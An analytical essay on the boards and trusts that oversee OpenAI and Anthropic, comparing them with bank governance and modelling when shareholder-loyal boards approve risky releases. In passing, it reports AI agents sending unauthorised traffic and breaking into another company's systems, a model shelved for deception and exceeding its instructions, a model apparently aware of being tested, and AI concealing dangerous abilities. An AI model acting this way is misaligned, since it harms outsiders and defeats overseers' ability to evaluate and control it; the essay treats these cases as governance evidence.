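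OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the nonprofit's directors kept control. OpenAI warned investors that its mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity took precedence over any obligation to earn a profit.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Sam Altman, the chief executive, Greg Brockman, the president and board chairman, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, all worked at the company. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. The board said that he had not been "consistently candid" with it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Four days later he was set to return, and most of the directors who had removed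 him were leaving.

The directors had every formal power they needed, but other people had more practical power.

| Group | Formal power | Practical power |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | Could dismiss the chief executive and choose new directors | Needed the staff to stay |
| Staff | None over the board | About 700 of 770 threatened to leave for Microsoft |
| Investors | No vote on directors | Could press for Altman's return and withhold future money |
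| Microsoft | No board seat | Supplied the computing, was the largest investor, and offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues |

The staff's threat worked rather like a bank run, with employees in place of depositors. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

Accounts of the directors' motives differ. According to OpenAI, an independent review by the law firm WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal. WilmerHale did the review for a committee of two new directors, and OpenAI published only a summary. Fried and Reiter (2026) write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the directors acted "apparently in part for safety-related reasons".

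Both accounts may be partly right. In a 2024 interview, Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If directors cannot rely on the chief executive's information about safety, they have a safety problem, even if no particular product has alarmed them. Toner's account fits Adams and Ferreira's theory that a chief executive may tell an independent board less. Altman's supporters dispute the board's view of him.

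### The directors who came afterwards

OpenAI's next directors had more experience running large organizations. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him, and D'Angelo kept his seat. In March 2024 Altman returned to the board and three new directors joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had led the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the head of the delivery company Instacart. By early 2025 OpenAI had added Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency; Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor; and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning. Summers left in November 2025.

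All of these people except Altman were independent of management when they were chosen, though Simo later became an OpenAI executive. None represented OpenAI's investors on the board. Most had expertise in business, law or government. Taylor and D'Angelo had both been chief technology officer of Facebook, but Kolter was the only new director who specialized in AI research.

In September 2026, OpenAI's nonprofit added a second specialist, Paul Christiano, who had led AI safety research at OpenAI and been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. Stokel-Walker reports that Kolter serves only on the nonprofit's board and Christiano attends meetings of the commercial company's board without a vote. This separates them from the pressure to make money, but neither votes when the company's board decides on strategy or the chief executive's future.

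### The conditions of 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change and attached conditions before they agreed not to oppose it.

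Under California's agreement with OpenAI, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs, can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Fried and Reiter add that the foundation can veto major transactions. The company's directors must also, according to Fried and Reiter, ignore investors entirely when they decide on safety and security, whereas no bank director in the studies of 2008 had a mandate like this.

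The directors' other roles make the mandate less reassuring. By May 2026 the foundation had put all but one of its directors on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers the agreement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly to give out grants. But with so many directors on both boards, she says, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation also owns more than a quarter of the company, so its wealth depends on the company's success. Hardly any of the foundation's directors are therefore independent of the business, although they are independent of its managers and other investors.

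Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal group of staff assesses its risks and recommends safeguards. To stop a release, the committee would have to intervene in that process, using information that comes largely from the company. Fried and Reiter describe the committee's power to block decisions but give no example of the committee using it. Aprill points out that OpenAI does not have to publish much about its governance, so the committee may have changed or delayed releases without the public knowing.

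The conditions may not be permanent either. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, one commentator quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The company told the Associated Press that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. They also say they fear that the way it communicated the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement.

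### Anthropic's trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This requirement is weaker than OpenAI's because Anthropic's directors may still consider profits when they make decisions about safety.

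Anthropic's main safeguard is a separate trust. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as having five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. The number of directors it could elect grew in stages as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. The stock pays nothing, so the trustees do not gain from it when the company prospers.

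Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, but Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the four trustees as of October 2026. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs a global health organization, and Richard Fontaine runs a think tank on national security. Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist who advises the US government on defence. None of them is a specialist in AI safety, although Anthropic says it wants that expertise on the trust. A fifth trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become Anthropic's head of global affairs. A trustee who might want a job at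 the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, whether or not that influenced Cuéllar.

### How many directors the trust controls

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. The company states in its registration document for the sale, *Form S-1* (2026), that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of the board. According to Stokel-Walker, that majority is four of the seven directors.

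The Associated Press article *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) gives a less favourable account. It reports that the trust elects three directors outright and other shareholders elect three. The trust also nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but the board's nominating committee must consent before that person can join or leave the board. Ortutay reports that the founders will probably control this committee. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published by KSL, explains that stock exchange rules would normally require the committee to be independent. Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board, and the company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. Anthropic's managers therefore have a say over the director who could break a tie.

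Before the share sale, the trust had not always filled the board seats it was entitled to fill. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops worked out who had elected each director as of 7 October (*Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026).

| Director | Elected by | Ties | Main expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Common shareholders | Chief executive and co-founder | AI research |
| Daniela Amodei | Common shareholders | President and co-founder | Management, AI policy |
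| Yasmin Razavi | Preferred shareholders | Partner at an investor, Spark Capital | Investment |
| Reed Hastings | Trust | None as a manager | Business (co-founder of Netflix) |
| Chris Liddell | Trust | None as a manager | Finance, government |
| Vas Narasimhan | Trust | None as a manager | Medicine, business (head of Novartis) |
| Vacant | Trust | | |

The seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, resigned in May. His departure left three directors on each side, and the chief executive could break a tie. Narasimhan had joined only in April, so before October the trust's directors had outnumbered the others for at most a few weeks. Either the trustees saw no urgency in filling the seat or they had trouble finding someone suitable.

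Three directors were independent of the managers and investors but got their seats from the trust. Razavi was independent of the managers but not of the investors. Of the directors, only the chief executive and the president had made their careers in AI, so the trust's directors relied on the people they oversaw or on outside advisers for technical judgement.

Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan runs a company that must prove its products safe before selling them, which may be useful experience. But neither has a background in AI, a gap similar to the lack of financial experience on the boards of German state banks.

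### Who can overrule the trustees

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by the company's outside lawyers, explains that a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company and some large, long-standing stockholders can also go to court to enforce the trust's terms. A critic argues in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that these provisions could leave the trustees with no real power.

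The danger depends on how large a majority is needed to override the trust, but Anthropic had not published the trust agreement when loops examined the structure in October. The certificate of incorporation contains no such override and allows the trust's special stock to become ordinary stock only if the trust agrees, so loops infers that the override must be in the unpublished agreement.

The share sale also changed who holds the votes. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders now has a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many new shares Anthropic sells. If most of the founders cannot agree, that share's votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Employees have a separate class of stock that carries votes on only a few matters. After reading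 the filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thinks looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

If Mowshowitz is right, the override mainly protects the managers. Outside investors would use it if the trustees cost them too much money, whereas founders and employees could also use it if the trustees opposed their plans. The founders may care more about safety than outside investors do, but then safety depends on the founders' judgement, and the trust adds little protection when that judgement is wrong.

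According to the filing, the trustees have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy. This seems to conflict with Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, which reports that the trust can block important decisions. A finding by loops may explain the difference: Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees could then ask their directors to vote against the action. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted by Ortutay, notes that if those directors disagreed, the trustees would have to replace them, and might not be able to remove a majority.

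Once most of the founders have left, the special share that gives them control will disappear, and directors will serve staggered three-year terms. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

### Guardians who do too much

Critics of these structures usually worry that the people who guard the mission will do too little, because they face constant pressure from founders, investors and staff who own shares. Fried and Reiter share this worry but argue that the guardians may also do too much. The guardians are unelected and have no money at stake, so they can harm investors and the mission at the same time.

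Fried and Reiter call this "Ben & Jerry's risk". When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that made its ice cream in Israel.

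Unilever then faced counterboycotts and lawsuits, and several US states sold their shares in it. It lost billions in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth, and its chief executive resigned. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls, even though the directors had set out to end those sales. In 2025 Unilever separated from its ice-cream business.

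Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The directors nearly wiped out the investors' stake, then lost their seats, and researchers with a reputation for caution eventually left to start competing companies. OpenAI may have become less safe as a result. Fried and Reiter think the 2025 restructuring did little to prevent a repeat, because the foundation still has full control. They prefer Anthropic's structure because it has what they call a "kill switch", which lets a large majority of stockholders dismiss the guardians. They published this argument in May 2026, before the founders received their special share.

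The two episodes show that a board can lose a dispute it is legally entitled to win, and damage its own cause. But they are weak evidence about guardians in general. Fried and Reiter found only three companies with guardians of this kind, and two of them had a public disaster. Ben & Jerry's directors also negotiated privately with Unilever for about twenty years, and may have won concessions that nobody outside has counted. And if OpenAI's directors acted mainly because they distrusted Altman, as the review concluded, an ordinary board with the same suspicions might have done the same thing just as badly.

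Losses to investors are also an odd measure of failure for such a board, because a board that never costs investors money has probably never had to choose the mission over profit. Anthropic's override makes a reckless decision by the trust less likely, but it also gives the trustees a reason to avoid a justified one. Aprill and Frazier worry about this kind of inaction, and whether directors close to the business or its founders will say no at all.

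### Developers that answer to a founder

Other developers have no separate body to protect a mission. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's special shares carry most of the votes, and Elon Musk has similar control of SpaceX, which took over his AI company xAI in February 2026. Independent directors at these companies can advise and object, but the founder can replace any who oppose him. Anthropic is now more like these companies than it was, although its founders do not elect most of the board. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares its new share structure with theirs.

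### Decisions the boards have and have not stopped

Altman's dismissal is still the clearest case of either board using its full power. It lasted four days and did not concern a particular release. If Toner's account is correct, nobody told OpenAI's board about ChatGPT before it came out a year earlier, so the board had no chance to restrain that release.

Anthropic's trust has chosen directors and advised the company's leaders, but this is weak evidence that it restrains the company. It is also unclear who would decide in a crisis. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, reads the filing as showing who can pause a release, and suggests that investors test whether those people could still do so if the company missed a revenue target. Frazier, however, has seen no explicit rule that a decision about a dangerous model must go to the board.

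Anthropic's strategy offers a little more evidence. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the company's business plan centers on using AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Many people who worry about AI consider this kind of self-improvement among the most dangerous things a developer could attempt. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. The board has not prevented the plan, but its directors may have judged that a cautious company should stay at the front of the field, which is close to Anthropic's own reason for existing.

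A director can also stop a risky release by speaking privately to the chief executive, and no outsider would hear of it. Gadinis expects to learn more now that Anthropic is a public company, because securities law requires it to disclose more and its investors will ask questions.

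## How far the evidence applies to developers of advanced AI

The mission-bound boards of AI developers have not existed long enough to show whether they make companies safer. People who recommend better boards therefore argue mostly from theory and from evidence in other industries, including banking. Banks and AI developers differ in ways that affect how much of the banking evidence applies.

### Proposals for better oversight

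OpenAI and Anthropic bound their directors to a public mission. Some proposals concern the staff who inform directors. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) recommends a team that checks whether the company's risk management works and reports directly to the board, independently of senior managers. The team would give directors a more accurate view of the danger, and employees could take their concerns to it. Schuett acknowledges that such a team slows work down, can come under managers' influence, and depends on its members' ability to spot bad practices.

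By 2025, many AI developers had made no written commitment to internal audit or a dedicated executive risk officer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published safety policies of 12 developers. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more or less than its policy suggests.

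Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, proposes giving safety teams some of the protections that the Federal Reserve has. At OpenAI in 2024, the company's leaders appointed the advisory group that reviewed dangerous capabilities. The board depended on that group for information, so it was overseeing the chief executive with the help of people he had chosen. Under Caputo's proposal, the board would ratify appointments to safety teams, managers would not be free to dismiss team members, and a separate fund would pay for the teams' work.

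Some evidence from banking supports this proposal, since banks whose risk officers had higher standing tended to have lower tail risk. Caputo accepts that the proposal would slow decisions and that developers would still need outside regulation.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Carter (2026) considers voluntary arrangements inadequate and wants Delaware to create a special type of company for AI developers. Each company would have a management board and a separate technical oversight board, and its systems would have to pass checks during development. Carter calls the German two-board model "proven", but the supervisory boards of Germany's state banks did not prevent heavy losses. A separate board helps only if its members understand what they oversee and have a reason to object.

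### Tallarita on incentives and cognitive distance

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, doubts that independence is enough. His *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) draws five lessons from Sam Altman's dismissal and return. One, as summarized by Board Agenda, is that directors who are independent of investors and executives also need something that encourages them to pursue the social goal, such as outside scrutiny of their decisions or suitable incentives. Removing a reason to favour profit doesn't give directors a reason to favour safety. A director on a fixed fee earns nothing extra for stopping a dangerous release and may make enemies by trying.

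Designing such incentives is difficult. In his Jotwell review of Tallarita's article, Matteo Gatti points out that companies know how to reward managers for raising the share price but have struggled to reward them for social or environmental results. Gatti thinks the alternative is to write specific duties into a company's contracts. But the lawyers who draft those contracts work for managers or investors, and nobody represents the public in the drafting.

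Tallarita also wants directors with more "cognitive distance", meaning that they see the risks of AI differently from the people who build it. He suggests that the board that dismissed Altman had too little of this distance because so many members were AI experts, and that the business people who replaced them might also have too little. The first example fits his argument poorly, since that board did confront its chief executive. The general point is more convincing, and it is consistent with the suggestion that financial experts on US bank boards were too comfortable with complicated products.

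Directors who think differently from the people they oversee also need enough knowledge to question them. The politicians on the boards of German state banks thought very differently from traders, but they were poorly equipped to question purchases of American mortgage securities. An AI developer probably needs some directors who can follow the technical evidence and others who do not share the developers' assumptions about it.

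Tallarita thinks even a well-designed board has limits. Staff can leave for a company without the same constraints, as they threatened to do at OpenAI, and Microsoft could in effect have bought OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Investors will prefer rivals that promise more profit. The right to switch off a system is useless if the system is already out of control. Tallarita therefore thinks good boards can help during a transition, after which governments should impose legal controls as strict as those on nuclear proliferation.

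### Banks and AI developers compared

| Feature | Banks | AI developers | Effect on the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt and deposit insurance | Mostly borrowed money, much of it guaranteed | No insured depositors | Weakens |
| Who bears a disaster | Creditors, taxpayers, the wider economy | Potentially anyone | Strengthens |
| Market pricing | Lenders price part of the danger | Almost nobody prices harm to outsiders | Strengthens |
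| Speed of change | Risks often build over years | Abilities can change within months | Weakens |
| Outside supervision | Supervisors can give orders | Evaluators can mostly only report | Weakens |
| Founder control | Rare at large US banks | Common | Weakens |
| Competition | Strong | Strong, and a rival may cause the same harm | Weakens |
| Cost of learning the facts | High | Probably higher | Strengthens |

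The biggest difference between banks and AI developers is debt. Srivastav (2015) traces the danger of shareholder-focused bank boards to heavy borrowing and taxpayers' guarantees, and an AI developer has no such guarantee. But it may have large fixed obligations. By one estimate, Anthropic's agreements to buy computing power over the eleven months to August 2026 came to as much as $517 billion. A company that must pay for that capacity has a reason to keep releasing products, but its suppliers can demand better terms if they think it might fail.

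Lenders who could lose money in a bank's disaster at least have a contract with the bank, and they can charge it more or stop lending. People harmed by an AI system may never have dealt with its developer, and the developer's share and debt prices leave out those people's losses. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, believe that investors have priced speed rather than risk. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, sees signs that investors react badly to talk of safety problems, but the investors may be reacting to the prospect of lost revenue.

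Because AI development moves quickly, directors of AI companies have less time to respond to problems than bank directors usually do. Silicon Valley Bank first exceeded its interest-rate limits more than five years before it failed. OpenAI engineers noticed in May 2026 that AI agents in internal tests were sending unauthorised traffic. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, nobody grasped its wider significance until an audit in July, by which time the agents had broken into parts of another company's systems. A board that met every three months could have had no meeting between the first warning and the audit.

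Unlike AI evaluators, bank supervisors do not depend on the bank's goodwill for their pay, follow a known sequence from questions to warnings to orders, and can act, for example by blocking a dividend. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but object that the evaluators still could not stop anything.

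The law adds little so far. California requires large developers to publish their safety policies and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. Banking also started with weak arrangements. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks supervised one another through their clearing house, which could expel members that failed its examinations.

Studies of ordinary bank boards are less relevant to a developer whose founder holds most of the votes, because the founder can replace independent directors. Banks with a large controlling owner are a closer comparison, and they generally took more risk. But a founder may want something other than the highest share price, which could make the company either more or less cautious.

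A bank that turns down bad mortgages makes its own failure less likely whatever other banks do, but an AI developer that holds back a dangerous system protects nobody if a rival releases a similar one.

Outside directors did worse at companies that were hard to learn about, and AI developers probably belong in that group. Stelling and colleagues warn that AI systems might conceal dangerous abilities. Jackson cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. Directors who rely on tests in simulations may be misled even when managers withhold nothing.

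### A dangerous gamble without debt

When a company can cause more harm than it is worth, limited liability lets shareholders push losses onto others even without debt. The lack of deposit insurance therefore matters less than it would if they needed debt to do so.

Suppose an AI developer is worth $500 billion and has no debt. It can release a system that has a 99% chance of adding $100 billion to its value and a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of harm to other people. If the disaster happens, the company gives everything it owns to the victims.

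The shareholders gain an expected $99 billion from success (99% of $100 billion) and lose an expected $5 billion from disaster (1% of $500 billion), for a net expected gain of $94 billion. The victims' uncompensated loss in a disaster would be $19.5 trillion, which at a 1% probability is an expected loss of $195 billion. Society as a whole therefore loses an expected $101 billion.

A board loyal to shareholders approves the release even if its directors are fully independent of the managers and know the exact probabilities. More experts would only confirm the numbers, and the audit team could report that everyone had followed the procedure.

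If *p* is the chance of disaster, *G* the gain, *V* the company's value and *H* the total harm, then

- shareholders gain if (1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *V*
- society gains if (1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *H*

With these figures, shareholders gain if the chance of disaster is below 16.7%, but society gains only if it is below about 0.5%. When the chance is between those two levels, a well-informed board serving shareholders will approve releases that harm society on average.

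Requiring shareholders to put in more of their own money, the usual remedy for banks, would not work here. Shareholders would refuse the gamble only if the company were worth more than $9.9 trillion.

Shareholders who own many other companies have more to lose, because a disaster would damage those investments too. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the big investment funds with money in AI also own parts of nearly every large company. But in this example the shareholders would refuse only if at least 48% of the victims' losses (94 ÷ 195) fell on their other investments, which is unlikely when much of the harm falls on people who own no shares. The calculation leaves out moral objections and fear of prosecution, either of which might also lead directors to refuse.

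### Would better boards reduce the danger?

The best reason to expect better boards to help is that managers often take risks that are bad even for their own shareholders. Suppose the managers in the example believe the chance of disaster is 1% when it is really 20%. A board that discovered the true figure would stop the release, because it would cost shareholders an expected $20 billion. Stopping it would also spare everyone else an expected loss of $3.9 trillion.

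Banking offers some evidence of this kind. Silicon Valley Bank's directors lacked adequate information about its risks, and German banks whose boards knew more about finance lost less. Vallascas and colleagues linked greater board independence to lower risk after 2009 at banks that governments had rescued. OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents were doing, which suggests that AI developers also have problems that better reporting could reduce.

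But a better-informed board that serves shareholders stops only the releases that would hurt shareholders. In the example, it would still allow any release with a danger between 0.5% and 16.7%. Regulators were also watching the rescued banks closely. AI developers have no comparable supervisor, so more independent directors may not have the same effect at these companies.

### Do boards amplify the aims of those they answer to?

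A second view is that a capable board makes a company better at pursuing the aims of whoever controls the board, whether or not those aims are safe. *The Board of Directors*, a discussion of bank boards published by Risk.net, argues that it makes little difference whether directors are independent of the bank, since shareholders elect them all. This view would explain why banks took more risk where shareholders had more power, and why experts seem to have favoured low capital before 2008 and high capital later, when regulators were stricter.

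On this view, reformers should change the mandate first. In the example, a board would refuse the release if it weighted each dollar of outsiders' losses at least 48% as heavily as a dollar of shareholders' gains. The law for public benefit corporations requires directors to balance these interests but sets no weights, so a board could approve the release and still say it had balanced them.

One objection is that a formal mandate may not determine whom directors answer to in practice. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way listed companies lose their social aims. In their account, a bidder offers shareholders a higher price because it plans to drop those aims. Each shareholder has too few votes to feel responsible for the outcome, so they accept. Boards that want to avoid a takeover therefore drop the aims first.

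*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that reducing shareholders' power does not solve this problem for AI developers. The company still depends on employees who are paid in shares and on large suppliers that have invested in it, and both groups also want profit. Altman's return supports this argument, because the staff and Microsoft helped bring it about without having a vote.

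Competition is a further difficulty because it can lead even a mission-bound board to approve a risky release. Suppose the board gives outsiders' losses the same weight as its own shareholders' gains, but thinks a rival may take the same gamble if it refuses. It will still approve the release if it puts the chance of the rival doing so above 52%, because refusing would then cost its shareholders more than it would be expected to save outsiders. Directors may also overestimate this chance, since a high estimate gives them a respectable reason to do what is profitable.

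The evidence for amplification is mostly about shareholders' power. Independence alone had no clear relation to earlier risk at the 296 financial firms. The Spanish savings banks are also a warning that a new mandate can fail if it is vague or if the people who appoint the directors have other aims.

### Does banking tell us much about AI at all?

The bank findings may not apply to AI developers, even if they are all correct. Banks fail in familiar ways, and regulators have records of many failures. Stelling and colleagues point out that older dangerous industries improved by learning from accidents, which AI developers may be unable to do if the first serious accident is irreversible. The bank studies also measured share returns, capital and bad loans, not whether a board prevented a technology from injuring people outside the company.

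This is a good reason not to apply any of the numbers to AI developers. The finding on financial experts at US banks also doesn't establish that AI safety researchers on a developer's board would have the same effect, because someone who has spent a career studying how AI systems fail may be more like a risk officer than an investment manager.

The conflict between shareholders and outsiders applies more readily to AI developers, because the example needs no feature of banking except limited liability. Directors in both industries also depend on managers for information. Society has long experience of companies developing new technologies that could improve lives or do massive harm, and Strine (2025) argues in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* that this history should shape how companies govern AI. Chemical plants, aircraft and medicines may be better guides than banks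 to physical harm, although their developers rarely faced the possibility that a product would resist attempts to control it.

The evidence from banks is more useful for testing the general claim that better boards reduce danger than for predicting what a particular AI developer's board will do. It gives strong reasons to doubt that independence or expertise is enough to reduce danger, and weaker reasons to think that either would make an AI developer more dangerous.

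### Evidence that would count

Records of board decisions would help most. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers record important decisions in a register before acting on them. Each entry would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, whether the company could still reverse course, and what happened afterwards. An outside supervisor would read the full register, and the public would see a summary.

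The number of decisions that changed after an objection would be more informative than the number of projects stopped. Frequent stops could mean a board is alert, or that staff keep proposing dangerous projects. A board with no recorded refusals might be passive, or managers might avoid bringing it plans they expect it to reject. The objections and the reasons for overruling them would help distinguish these cases.

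AI developers' decisions to delay releases are already public. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it did so because the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Some users promised to switch to Anthropic. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

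These decisions are good evidence that developers will sometimes give up revenue for safety. They are weaker evidence about boards, because a safety executive explained the first decision and the chief executive announced the second. A model that deceives its users is also bad for business, so a board that cared only about shareholders might have withheld GPT-6.1 Astra too. A clearer test would be a case where directors overruled managers to stop a release that was likely to be profitable and was dangerous mainly to outsiders.

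The best evidence about cause would come from a law like Carter's that applied only to developers above a certain size. But researchers would have very few companies to compare, and some might stay small to avoid the rule. The comparison would be more convincing if several countries introduced such laws at different times.

Researchers could not use disasters as the outcome. If ten developers each had a 1% chance of causing one every year, there would be a 37% chance of none in a decade. If better boards halved the risk, the chance of none would rise to 61%, so a decade without a disaster would be weak evidence that the boards had worked. Researchers would have to count smaller events, such as systems escaping their test environments and known faults remaining when a model is released, and measure how long it takes for the board to hear of a problem after its first sign. A reform could also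 make companies better at finding and reporting such events, so a rise in the count just after a board changed might be a good sign.
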